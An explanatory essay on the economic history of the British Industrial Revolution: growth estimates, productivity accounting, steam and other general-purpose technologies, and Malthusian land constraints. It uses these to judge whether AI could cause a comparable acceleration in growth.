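# Can the Industrial Revolution Be Reproduced? The Conditions of Industrial Growth and the Comparison with AI

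## What happened in Britain, and what reproducing it could mean

The Industrial Revolution took place in Britain between about 1760 and 1850. Cloth and iron makers increasingly used power-driven machinery, coal became the main fuel of industry, and income per person began a rise that has never since stopped for long. Average income in England had only roughly doubled in the six centuries before 1700. Sustained growth later spread to continental Europe and the United States, then to Japan and other parts of Asia. Economists still disagree about why it began where and when it did.

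Reproducing the Industrial Revolution could mean that a society industrialises with nobody to copy, that a poor country adopts the techniques of a rich one, or that growth jumps again in the countries that already lead the world, as some people expect to happen with artificial intelligence. Evidence about one of these can be nearly worthless for the others, so it helps to know first what happened in Britain and how fast.

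### The inventions and their reach

The cotton industry changed most visibly. John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 sped up weaving, and spinners could not keep up with the demand for thread. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny (about 1764), Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) and Samuel Crompton's mule (1779) each multiplied what one spinner could make. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, though hand weavers outnumbered power looms for decades.

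The decisive step in ironmaking was a change of fuel. In 1709 Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke, which is coal baked to drive off its impurities, so furnaces no longer had to depend on charcoal. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 let ironmasters refine the metal with coal too. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 was still pumping water out of mines in the 1780s. James Watt patented an improvement in 1769 that made the engine use less coal, and later versions could drive machinery as well as pump. The first public railway to use steam locomotives opened between Stockton and Darlington in 1825, and a national network followed in the 1840s.

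A list like this gives a misleading picture of the whole economy. Nicholas Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, points out that water power mattered more than steam in British industry until about 1830, and that steam contributed most to productivity in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, nearly a hundred years after Watt's patent. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of British workers, fewer than domestic service and distribution. Industry's share of employment rose from 34% in 1759 to 46% in 1851, but Britain was already unusual before most of the famous machines existed, with a third of its workers in industry and not much more than a third on the land.

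### How historians measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Economists adjust it for price changes when they compare years. GDP per person is GDP divided by population, and it is close to average income because what buyers spend becomes someone's earnings. Total GDP can grow quickly while income per person stands still if population grows just as fast.

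Nobody kept national accounts in 1750, so historians have had to reconstruct them. In *British Economic Growth and Development*, Stephen Broadberry (2022) describes how he and his colleagues did this for every year from 1270 to 1870. They estimated farm output by multiplying the acreage of each crop by its yield, which they took from medieval manorial accounts, then from inventories of dead farmers' property, and then from the account books of working farms. No such records cover 1492 to 1553, so they inferred farm output for those years from wages and prices. They estimated iron output by working out when each blast furnace was in operation. They had less evidence for services and assumed, for instance, that housing and domestic service grew in step with population. Given these gaps, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point between two periods should be given little weight, though a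 difference of half a point deserves more.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. Its growth is whatever remains of output growth after one subtracts the contribution of extra inputs. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, uses a version with capital and labour only:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

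Here α is the share of profits in national income, which Crafts sets at 0.40. Between 1800 and 1830 British output grew by 1.62% a year, capital by 1.59% and hours worked by 1.33%. Extra capital then accounts for 0.636 percentage points of annual growth and extra labour for 0.798, which leaves about 0.19 for TFP. This remainder, which the economist Moses Abramovitz called "some sort of measure of our ignorance", includes new technology, but also better organisation, errors in the data and anything else the formula omits.

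Broadberry adds land and education to the inputs and finds that total factor productivity grew by 0.31% a year from the 1690s to the 1830s, while GDP per person grew by 0.34%. Productivity therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in income per person. The additional people, workdays and equipment mostly kept income per person from falling as the population grew. Some economists date steady productivity growth from about 1600, well before the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

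The level of income is how rich people are, and the growth rate is how fast that level rises. Suppose an invention makes every worker 20% more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth is about 1.8 percentage points higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate, though people stay 20% richer than they would have been. Britain's case is remarkable because growth continued after each invention had spread.

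### The Crafts–Harley revision

For a generation after the Second World War, the standard account was more dramatic than the one above. In a widely read 1960 book, Walt Rostow described a "take-off" in which investment surged, cotton and iron drove growth in the rest of the economy, and overall growth jumped within a few decades. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated in 1962 that the economy grew very fast in the early nineteenth century. Charles Feinstein used their estimates in 1981 to put output growth at 2.7% a year and TFP growth at 1.3% a year for 1801 to 1830.

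Deane and Cole started from money incomes in a few benchmark years and used a price index to convert them into real output. Crafts explains that the index was a poor choice. An index that falls further than prices did makes output growth look faster than it was. C. Knick Harley's new index of industrial production in 1982 and Crafts's new national estimates in 1985 both showed much slower growth, and the two men restated their case together in 1992. Broadberry's team later built up its figures sector by sector from the output side and found slightly slower growth still for the first three decades of the century.

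The revision lowers Feinstein's estimate of annual output growth from 2.7% to 1.62%, and his estimate of TFP growth from 1.3% to 0.19%. For the years after 1830, the old and new estimates of output growth are close, at 2.5% and about 2.4%, but the estimate of TFP growth still drops from 0.8% to 0.46%. The TFP estimates are lower partly because historians can now estimate hours worked, whereas Feinstein had only the number of workers.

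Growth could be slow in an age of great inventions because the industries they improved were a small part of the economy. If a group of industries makes up a tenth of the economy and raises its productivity by 3% a year, and nothing else improves, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.3% a year. Rapid progress in cotton spinning could not raise national income much while shopkeepers, servants, builders and tailors worked as their grandparents had.

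Later corrections have not all gone the same way. New evidence on occupations showed that mid-eighteenth-century Britain was more industrial than economic historians in the 1980s had assumed. Fewer workers therefore moved into industry during the Industrial Revolution, and more of industry's growth must have come from rising output per worker. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution*, Crafts raises the estimate for industrial labour productivity, though it stays below what writers claimed before the revision. His last review of the subject, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), still finds a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

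Gregory Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* emphasizes how sudden the change was. Efficiency growth in successful economies rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800 in England, which Clark regards as the blink of an eye in human history. On his scale of millennia, even a gradual rise over four or five decades would look sudden. The remaining disagreement is over when productivity began to grow. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, find that trend growth per person was zero until the 1660s and then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. None of these authors returns to the very fast growth estimates that Deane and Cole made for the early nineteenth century.

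### Persistence more than speed

Broadberry's figures let us compare the Industrial Revolution with earlier periods of prosperity. The first two rows below cover England, and the others cover Great Britain.

| Period | GDP per person, % a year | Population, % a year | GDP, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1350s–1400s | 0.76 | −1.06 | −0.30 |
| 1650s–1700 | 0.82 | −0.04 | 0.78 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
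| 1750s–1800s | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| 1800s–1850s | 0.74 | 1.34 | 2.08 |
| 1700–1870 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.31 |

Income per person grew slightly faster in the half-century after the Black Death than in the first half of the nineteenth century, because plague had killed a large part of the population and left the survivors with more land and tools each. The same thing happened more mildly after 1650, when the population drifted down. This kind of growth ends as soon as the population recovers. Before the nineteenth century, income per person had never risen at such a rate while the population grew by more than 1% a year. *British and European Industrialization* (Harley 2013) defines modern economic growth by this combination.

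Britain's growth was ordinary by present standards. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart 2026) puts British GDP growth in its strongest years at 2.3% a year, compared with an average of 2.2% for the United States between 2000 and 2025. Crafts (2014) estimates that population growth accounted for 1.4 points of Britain's 2.3% annual growth between 1830 and 1860, and that income per person rose by only 0.9% a year. The American population has grown more slowly than 1.4% a year since 2000, so American income per person has risen faster than Britain's did in those three decades.

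Still, faster growth was part of the change. In Broadberry's data, total output grew by no more than 0.81% a year in any period before 1700, and the rate in the early nineteenth century was two and a half times that. Such growth was new for Britain, though it seems unremarkable today.

According to Broadberry, Britain differed from other European economies mainly in how it fared in bad years. From the Middle Ages on, European economies grew for a while and then shrank, which cancelled the gains. Italy was richer in 1400 than in 1850. Britain had fewer and milder contractions, so each spell of growth started from a higher level than the one before, and the gains compounded. English income grew by an average of 0.13% a year from 1086 to 1700, which multiplied it by about 2.2 over 614 years. At 0.48% a year, British income grew by the same multiple in the 170 years to 1870.

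### The arithmetic of growth rates

Growth rates are easy to misjudge because growth compounds. An economy that grows at a rate g a year becomes (1 + g)ⁿ times its original size after n years. To become M times as large in n years, it must grow at a rate of M^(1/n) − 1 a year.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich, which sounds like a great deal, takes growth of 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6% a year, and after another fifteen years at that rate people would be a hundred times as rich. The table applies the same formula to several rates.

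| Growth a year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years | Multiple after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48% | 145 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | about 2,600 |

A slow start raises the growth rate needed later. If an economy is to double within fifteen years but grows at 2% a year for the first five, it must grow by about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

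The last row of the table shows the usual threshold for what the literature on AI calls explosive growth. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) defines it as growth in world output of 30% a year, which doubles the world economy every two to three years. World output has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, so the threshold is ten times that rate. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification. Britain and the United States took 70 years, from 1880 to 1950, to bring electricity into their factories and homes, and at ten times the pace they would have taken seven years.

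His measure is total world output, which includes the effect of population growth. The British figures usually compared with it are for income per person in one country. A writer who switches between the two should say so, because growth in world output can speed up even when growth in the leading countries does not. Davidson notes that this happened between 1900 and 1960, when more countries began to catch up with the leaders.

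### Three senses of reproduction

**Independent recurrence** means industrialisation that arises without a prior example to copy. Direct evidence would be a second society that reached sustained growth without knowing about the first, and there is none. By the time anyone could have looked for one, British goods, gunboats and engineers had reached most of the world. The indirect evidence is how close other societies had come before contact, whether inventors in different places came up with the same devices independently, and how often earlier periods of rising prosperity faded. Jack Goldstone calls such periods efflorescences, and a long record of them counts against the idea that prosperity leads to industry by itself.

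Crafts argues that favourable conditions may give a small chance of a key invention in any one year but a sizeable chance over the long run. If the chance is one in two hundred each year, for example, a society has a 63% chance of making the invention within two centuries and a 37% chance of not making it. A society's failure to industrialise by 1800 would then be weak evidence about what it might have done by 2000.

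It is also hard to say what "independent" means, because Britain did not industrialize in isolation. Patrick O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, accepts the steam engines of Newcomen and Watt, Cort's iron puddling and Arkwright's spinning frame as more or less British. But the son of a Huguenot refugee invented roller spinning, and Lancashire's bleachers, dyers and printers drew on skills that craftsmen in India, the Ottoman Empire, Sweden and France had perfected. If the Industrial Revolution depended on developments across Eurasia, then neither China nor France is a fully independent second case.

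**Catch-up industrialisation** is one country's adoption of techniques that already exist elsewhere. The evidence for it is plentiful and fairly easy to read: most of the workforce leaves farming and other primary production, income per person rises for decades along with population, and the gap with the leading countries narrows. Failures are as informative as successes. Basil Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* contrasts Japan and South Korea, which were about as poor around 1900 as sub-Saharan Africa is today, with Argentina, which was then among the richest countries and has since fallen behind the leaders. Fast growth in a country that is catching up doesn't show that the technological frontier has advanced, because the country can install in ten years what others took a century to work out. Success also doesn't mean that the country has repeated Britain's history. O'Brien objects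 strongly to treating Britain as the model case and argues that each country industrialised along a path set by its own circumstances.

**A second acceleration** would be a lasting rise in frontier growth by a large multiple. Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the technologically leading economies, which have nobody ahead to copy. Faster frontier growth would count as evidence only if it continued after the technology behind it had finished spreading. Two or three good decades are not enough. Broadberry's figures for the United Kingdom show income per person growing by 2.4% a year from 1950 to 1973, but by 1.7% a year from then to 1995 and 0.3% a year from 2007 to 2018.

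The size of the multiple required is a matter of judgement, and the British precedent gives limited guidance. Matt Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, uses growth per person of 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and about 1.02% from 1850 to 1913, which is about a fifteenfold increase. Broadberry's averages for 1086 to 1700 and 1700 to 1870 give an increase of less than fourfold. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the starting rate is so close to zero that small changes in the dates greatly change the ratio.

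Clancy adds that ten times the long-run average growth rate was then only 0.7%, which an ordinary good year could reach. He therefore measures the acceleration against the normal year-to-year variation in growth. By that measure, an equivalent jump today would raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year. This would be far smaller than explosive growth and much harder to recognise while it was happening.

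### Four cases

Meiji Japan is a clear case of catch-up industrialisation. After 1868 its government set out to acquire Western techniques, and Japan became the first industrial power in Asia. This is strong evidence that industry could develop far from Britain's coal, law and religion. But we can learn almost nothing from its example about whether Japan would have industrialised alone, since it opened its ports under pressure from powers that already had steamships.

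If an island society that had never heard of Britain developed machinery and entered sustained growth, that would be an independent recurrence, even if it happened three centuries later and with windmills instead of steam engines. If the society prospered for a century and then fell back, that would be an efflorescence. Because the case is imaginary, we can only judge which outcome is likely from a theory of what caused the Industrial Revolution in Britain. The disputes over land, wages, knowledge and institutions therefore matter much more for independent recurrence than for catch-up, where we can count the countries that have done it.

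The United States is a less clear case. Its growth turned upward between 1790 and 1830, and according to Joshua Rosenbloom, borrowing from Britain played an important part, so the country began by catching up. By the start of the twentieth century it had the highest income per person in the world. Halperin puts its growth at a steady 2% a year for the last 150 years, with a temporary dip for the Great Depression. Running water, electricity, cars, computers and the web all arrived in that time, and none of them changed the trend. This steady growth continued the earlier acceleration, so there has been no second acceleration since 1870.

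British income per person grew by about 1% a year at most before 1913, so growth at the frontier roughly doubled when the United States took the lead. This could be counted as a second acceleration, though it is small compared with the tenfold increase that explosive growth requires. It is also a reason not to treat the British growth rate of 1850 as the full result of the Industrial Revolution.

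Last, suppose that AI raises growth of income per person in the leading economies from 2% to 5% a year. Moll and Imas regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years than anything above 10%, though they call even 4–5% massive. Whether this would reproduce the Industrial Revolution depends on how long it lasted. Ten years at 5% followed by a return to 2% would permanently raise the level of income by about a third, but not its long-run growth rate. If growth stayed at 5% for two or three generations, it would easily exceed Clancy's 2.8%, and most economists would accept that something comparable to the British change had happened, though the rate would still be a sixth of Davidson's threshold. In the tenth year of the boom, the GDP figures would be the same in both cases, and telling them apart would require knowing why growth had risen.

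## General-purpose technologies and the method of invention

One common explanation for a rise in growth is the arrival of a technology that almost every industry can use. Steam power is the usual example for Britain, and economists who expect AI to raise growth often compare it with steam, electricity and the computer. The comparison needs care because the United States adopted both electricity and computers without a change in its long-run growth rate.

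*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1995) gives the standard definition of a general-purpose technology: many industries use it as an input, it has a lot of room for improvement, and improving it makes research in those industries more productive. The electric motor is an example. Factories, railways and households all used it, engineers kept making it better, and each improvement let the makers of tools and appliances design new products. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity, AI and military strength, points out that people use screws nearly everywhere but only to fasten things, so the screw does not meet the definition.

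This definition does not specify how the technology affects growth. A growth acceleration is a rise in an economy's growth rate from any cause, and an industrial revolution is a change in how a whole society earns its living. A machine with a single use can transform an industry, as the spinning mule did, and an economy can adopt a general-purpose technology without growing any faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date US electrification to 1894–1930 and the country's information technology era to the years since 1971. They find that productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than at other times.

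### What steam added to British growth

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much of the growth in British output per worker came from steam. Steam could contribute if workers had more steam-powered equipment or if steam power became cheaper to provide.

contribution of steam = s × growth of steam capital per worker + v × TFP growth in steam

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam equipment, and v is the value of steam's output relative to GDP.

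Stationary steam engines drove mills and pumps, and their horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910. Income from these engines was 2.2% of national income, so extra engines added 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Crafts calculated the second term from the fall in the cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost its user £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. Multiplying the £3.9 saving by 9.66 million horsepower gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, that adds another 0.05 points a year, which brings the total for stationary engines to 0.14.

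Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the results in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

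Steam power contributed very little to growth before 1830 because there was so little of it. Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 165,000 in 1830. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in those three decades, as fast as it did after 1870, but income from the engines was only 0.4% of national income, so their contribution was less than 0.02 percentage points a year (0.004 × 3.9).

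Steam engines were expensive to run, so few people bought them. Newcomen's engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and Watt's burned 12.5. In Manchester, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Higher steam pressure would eventually cut coal use to 5 pounds and then to 2, but it required much better boilers. Engineers in Cornwall worked on high pressure early because coal was very expensive there. Mill owners in Lancashire had cheap coal and cared more about reliable power, so high-pressure engines did not pay for them until the 1840s. The problem was worse at sea, where coal took up room that could have held cargo. Even in 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were uneconomic.

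The formula leaves out spillovers, which are gains that steam made possible in other industries without earning anything for the owners of steam equipment. Crafts has good reasons to think they were small before 1850. Inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow. Spillovers may have been larger later. The Corliss engine, which first ran in Britain in 1861, delivered smooth and economical power that suited large factories. Counting spillovers would increase the estimate of steam's influence, but it would also place even more of that influence after the Industrial Revolution.

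The table may also overstate steam's contribution. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that investors in engines and railway shares could otherwise have put their money into something else with a similar return. On that view, only the second term of the formula counts, and steam's contribution in its best two decades falls from 0.41 points to 0.21. Using a similar calculation, G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine.

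New technology can still account for Britain's faster growth if technologies other than steam are included. Crafts (2002) estimated in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that labour productivity grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860. Cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways together contributed 0.46 points of this, about as much as productivity growth had risen since the period before 1780. Crafts's later estimates of overall productivity growth are lower, so the exact shares are doubtful, but steam was only one of many improvements and a minor one for most of the period.

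### Electricity and computing

Thomas Edison began to distribute electric power in New York in 1882, but the large gains in American productivity came in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used the new power. In a steam-driven factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The main benefits came only after each machine had its own motor, because managers could then lay out the factory to suit the flow of work. To make this change, owners had to redesign buildings as well as buy motors.

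Crafts puts electricity's contribution at 0.54 percentage points of the 2.15% annual growth in American labour productivity between 1899 and 1929. Electrical equipment in use accounts for 0.24 points, productivity gains in the electrical industries for 0.06, and spillovers from the redesign of factories for another 0.24.

Computing contributed more. It accounted for 0.68 percentage points of American productivity growth of 1.36% in 1974–90, and 1.79 points of 2.43% in 1996–2001. Yet the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts replied that computing's contribution was already large by historical standards before 1995, and that the real puzzle was why economists had expected a larger contribution sooner.

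| Technology | Place and period | Contribution, points a year | Includes spillovers | Wait for a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1850–70 | 0.41 | No | About 80 years from Watt's patent |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.54 | Yes | About 40 years from Edison's 1882 network |
| Computing | United States, 1974–90 | 0.68 | No | – |
| Computing | United States, 1996–2001 | 1.79 | No | About 25 years from 1971 |

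The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Without spillovers, electricity's contribution is 0.30 points, less than steam's in its best two decades. The American figures also cover only private business outside farming, whereas the British ones cover the whole economy. Computing's lead is too large for these differences to explain, although Crafts estimates that a little under 0.2 points of it comes from the way American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

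Crafts also concludes that the wait has become shorter. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) quotes him attributing this to better science, more spending on research and more sophisticated capital markets. These reasons are sensible, but three cases are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of each wait depends on the starting date. Counting from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, computing took about fifty years to have its largest effect, longer than electricity took.

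### Why growth stayed near 2%

Electricity and computing are both general-purpose technologies, and both had measurable effects on productivity. If such a technology were enough to cause a second acceleration, American growth should have settled at a higher rate after at least one of them, but it did not. A new technology may therefore be general-purpose and very useful without being a reason to expect a lasting increase in the growth rate.

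A technology can contribute 0.54 points to growth without raising growth by that much. As electric motors spread, steam engines contributed less, and some of the money that firms spent on motors would otherwise have bought other equipment. A technology's contribution also fades once it has spread. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect growth for longer, because it keeps improving and prompts further inventions, but Crafts notes that this effect will also fade once the technology's possibilities run out.

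The late 1990s came closest to an acceleration. American labour productivity growth rose by 0.89 percentage points between 1991–95 and 1996–2001, and computing's contribution rose by 0.92 points, enough to account for the whole increase. But the faster growth lasted only about a decade.

A defender of general-purpose technologies can reply that growth would have fallen without them. If the gains from each technology eventually run out, growth may have stayed at 2% because new technologies arrived in time. Baily and colleagues make a related point that AI will raise growth only if it adds more than the economy loses as the effects of earlier information technology fade. Crafts's figures are consistent with the defender's reply. Without the 0.68 percentage points from computing, American productivity growth in 1974–90 would have been half as high, unless other investment had filled the gap.

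This is difficult to test because nobody can observe a United States without electricity. One possible test is to look for a slump after one technology is exhausted and before the next is ready. Some economists thought they had found one in late Victorian Britain, between steam and electricity. Crafts rejects that explanation because steam's total contribution fell by only 0.1 points after 1870, and within industry the contribution of additional engines rose from 0.18 to 0.39 points. But if steam had not run out, we can learn little from the episode about what happens when a technology does, so the reply remains plausible.

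Even so, this doesn't support the stronger claim that a new general-purpose technology would raise the growth rate. A technology that only makes up for the fading contribution of an older one keeps growth at 2%. To raise growth from 2% to 5%, a technology would have to add three percentage points beyond the contribution it replaced. Computing in its best years added 1.79 points, before subtracting the contribution of whatever it replaced. AI might be powerful enough to add more, but the argument would then have to rest on how AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies such as the electric motor.

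### A method of invention

In *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, Crafts (2021) later argued that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid short-run productivity growth, and that this new method raised technological progress in the long run.

The phrase "the method of invention" comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's chapter "The Nineteenth Century" in *Science and the Modern World* (1925). Whitehead thought that writing was a greater invention than the steam engine, but that it had taken about a thousand years to develop, whereas the steam engine took about a hundred. He argued that people in the nineteenth century learned to turn scientific ideas into working products by attacking one difficulty after another, and that they came to expect the next advance. Professionals replaced amateurs, and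 progress no longer depended on an occasional genius.

A hypothetical example shows why a better method of invention could matter more than any single machine. Suppose a country's productivity grows by 0.5% a year. A new engine raises it by an extra 20% over a decade, after which growth returns to 0.5%. In a second country, a better way of organising research doubles the flow of useful inventions, and growth rises from 0.5% to 1%. The first country is well ahead after ten years, but the second overtakes it after about 37 years, and its lead keeps growing. An early comparison would show little sign of the more important change, which fits the slow growth of the Industrial Revolution. The example assumes that inventions do not become harder to find. If they do, the second country's advantage will shrink.

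A technology can be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, and the line between them is not perfectly clear because Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's third criterion for a general-purpose technology also concerns research. An electric motor makes research more productive by giving designers new things to build with motors, whereas a method of invention changes how people do research, even on products unrelated to it. Baily and colleagues define a method of invention as something that makes research more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation, and give the compound microscope as an example.

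*The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon 2022) provides the best quantitative evidence that British invention changed in this way. It follows the people who took out patents. Almost none of them were engineers before 1760. Engineers accounted for about 10% of British patents in 1800–1810, 20% by the 1840s and just under 30% by the 1860s. They produced more patents per decade than other inventors, and better ones by several measures. They also collaborated more often and worked in more fields. French patents from 1791 to 1843 show no similar rise, and many of the engineers who patented in France were British.

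Hanlon compares the same people at different points in their careers and finds that they became more productive, and took on more co-inventors, once they called themselves engineers. This makes it less likely that successful inventors simply adopted the title, though an inventor whose career was already advancing quickly might have done all of these things at once. In Hanlon's model, people who design things for a living get better at it, as Adam Smith described, and the resulting flow of inventions moves the economy from slow growth to fast. The patents are good evidence that specialists appeared and were productive, but the link to national growth comes from the model, and Hanlon presents it as one mechanism among several.

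To show that a technology is a method of invention, we would need evidence that people who use it produce more useful inventions than similar people who do not, and that they do so in many fields. Popularity with researchers is not enough, since nearly every scientist once used a typewriter. The rate of progress would also have to stay higher after everyone had adopted the technology, because a tool that speeds up research only once is a single improvement, like the light bulb. For Hanlon's engineers, the evidence on productivity and breadth is good. It is harder to establish whether progress stayed higher because of them, since schools, markets and science were changing too.

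Hanlon dates the change in Britain from the 1760s, but Whitehead placed its full development in the nineteenth century and chiefly in Germany, whose technical schools and universities trained researchers systematically. If Whitehead was right, the new method came too late to start the Industrial Revolution, though it could help explain why growth continued.

A new method of invention may also not be enough to produce a second acceleration. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) associates such methods with industrial revolutions in general and counts AI as another, and Crafts thinks AI may start a fourth industrial revolution if it raises the productivity of research. But earlier changes in research have not always coincided with faster growth. Frontier growth rose when the United States took the lead, around the time that systematic industrial research spread there and in Germany.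 It has not risen again, although computers have since transformed observation, analysis and communication in every science.

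## Land, coal and the release from a fixed input

Better techniques raise output, but for most of history they did not make ordinary people richer for long. When income rose, more children survived, a larger population had to share the same land, and income per person fell back. Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798, and economists call such an economy Malthusian. Land is its fixed input, meaning that production needs it and people cannot readily expand its supply. Some economists think labour is a fixed input today. If Britain came to depend less on land during the Industrial Revolution, output growth could have risen sharply without a comparable rise in productivity growth.

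### The Malthusian model

Suppose an economy makes everything from land and labour:

output = A × land^α × labour^(1−α)

A is productivity, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output depends on land. If α is 0.5, then 1% more land raises output by about 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour. Doubling both would double output. But nobody can double the land, and doubling labour alone raises output by only 41%, because 2^0.5 is 1.41.

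Employers who compete for workers keep hiring until one more worker adds only as much output as the wage costs. The wage therefore equals the extra output of the last worker, which is the derivative of output with respect to labour:

wage = (1 − α) × A × (land ÷ labour)^α

With land and productivity unchanged, doubling the population multiplies the wage by 2^(−α). Wages fall by 29% if α is 0.5 and by about 7% if α is 0.1.

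In the other half of the model, population responds to income. Suppose an invention raises A by 10%. Wages rise by 10% at once, and the population starts to grow. When α is 0.5, wages return to their old level once the population has grown by 21%. When α is 0.1, the population has to grow by 159% before the gain disappears, which would take so long that other inventions would probably arrive first.

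### Wages and population since 1250

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, apply this model to England between 1250 and 1870. In logarithms, the wage equation becomes

log wage = constant + log A − α × log labour

Anyone who knows wages, population and α can work out how productivity changed. The wage data come from Clark's series for unskilled building workers, adjusted for prices. The population figures before 1540 are based on village and manor records, and the later ones on an established reconstruction by historical demographers.

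Repeated plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose a great deal. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had risen in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together for the first time.

α is hard to estimate because population affects wages and wages also affect population, so a simple correlation mixes the two effects. The Black Death of 1348 helps separate them because it killed people for reasons that had little to do with English wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s and skip the 1350s, when a new law tried to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They divide the rise in log wages by the fall in log population and get a slope of 0.70. At that slope, the loss of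 32% of the population, their estimate of the plague's effect, raises wages by about 31%.

The slope equals α if land and labour are the only inputs. In their full model, output also depends on capital, with an exponent β. A smaller population needs fewer ploughs and buildings, so capital falls too, and once it has adjusted, the slope is α ÷ (1 − β). They put α at 0.54 and β at 0.23, which again gives a slope of 0.70 (0.54 ÷ 0.77).

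The table shows their estimates of productivity growth, in per cent a decade, from three versions of the model.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital, α constant | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| With capital, α can change after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

They prefer the estimates in the last row, which are about 0.2% a year before 1800 and 0.5% a year between 1810 and 1860. These are not far from Broadberry's average of 0.31% for the 1690s to the 1830s. Growth most likely began in 1600, but this date is uncertain. In the simplest version, there is a 60% probability that growth began before 1640 and a 73% probability that it began before 1680.

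They also find that the English population responded slowly to income. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took between 116 and 354 years to recover half its loss. A Malthusian economy could therefore stay prosperous for centuries. With land as important as it was in the Middle Ages, steady productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually have doubled wages, which would have fallen back only slowly after that growth stopped. This may explain some of Goldstone's efflorescences.

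### Evidence from land rents

The three versions differ most after 1810, and the difference depends on what happened to land. Rents rose only modestly, even though England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860 and capital also grew quickly. If production had still depended on land as much as before, many more people and much more equipment would have had to share the same fields, and rents would have soared.

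In competitive markets, landowners receive a share α of output and workers receive 1 − α − β, so

total rent ÷ total wages = α ÷ (1 − α − β)

When wages and population grow much faster than rents, the left side of the equation falls, so the right side must fall too. Bouscasse and colleagues use a matching equation for capital to work out β. They find that α fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860, while the exponents on capital and labour rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and from 0.23 to 0.36, respectively.

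A lower α means that extra labour and capital add more to output. If both grow by 10%, output grows by about 4.5% with the exponents of 1760 and about 7% with those of 1860. Workers also gain directly, because they receive a larger share of output. If α is constant, extra capital and productivity have to account for the whole rise in wages, which requires productivity growth of 16% a decade, compared with 5% if α falls.

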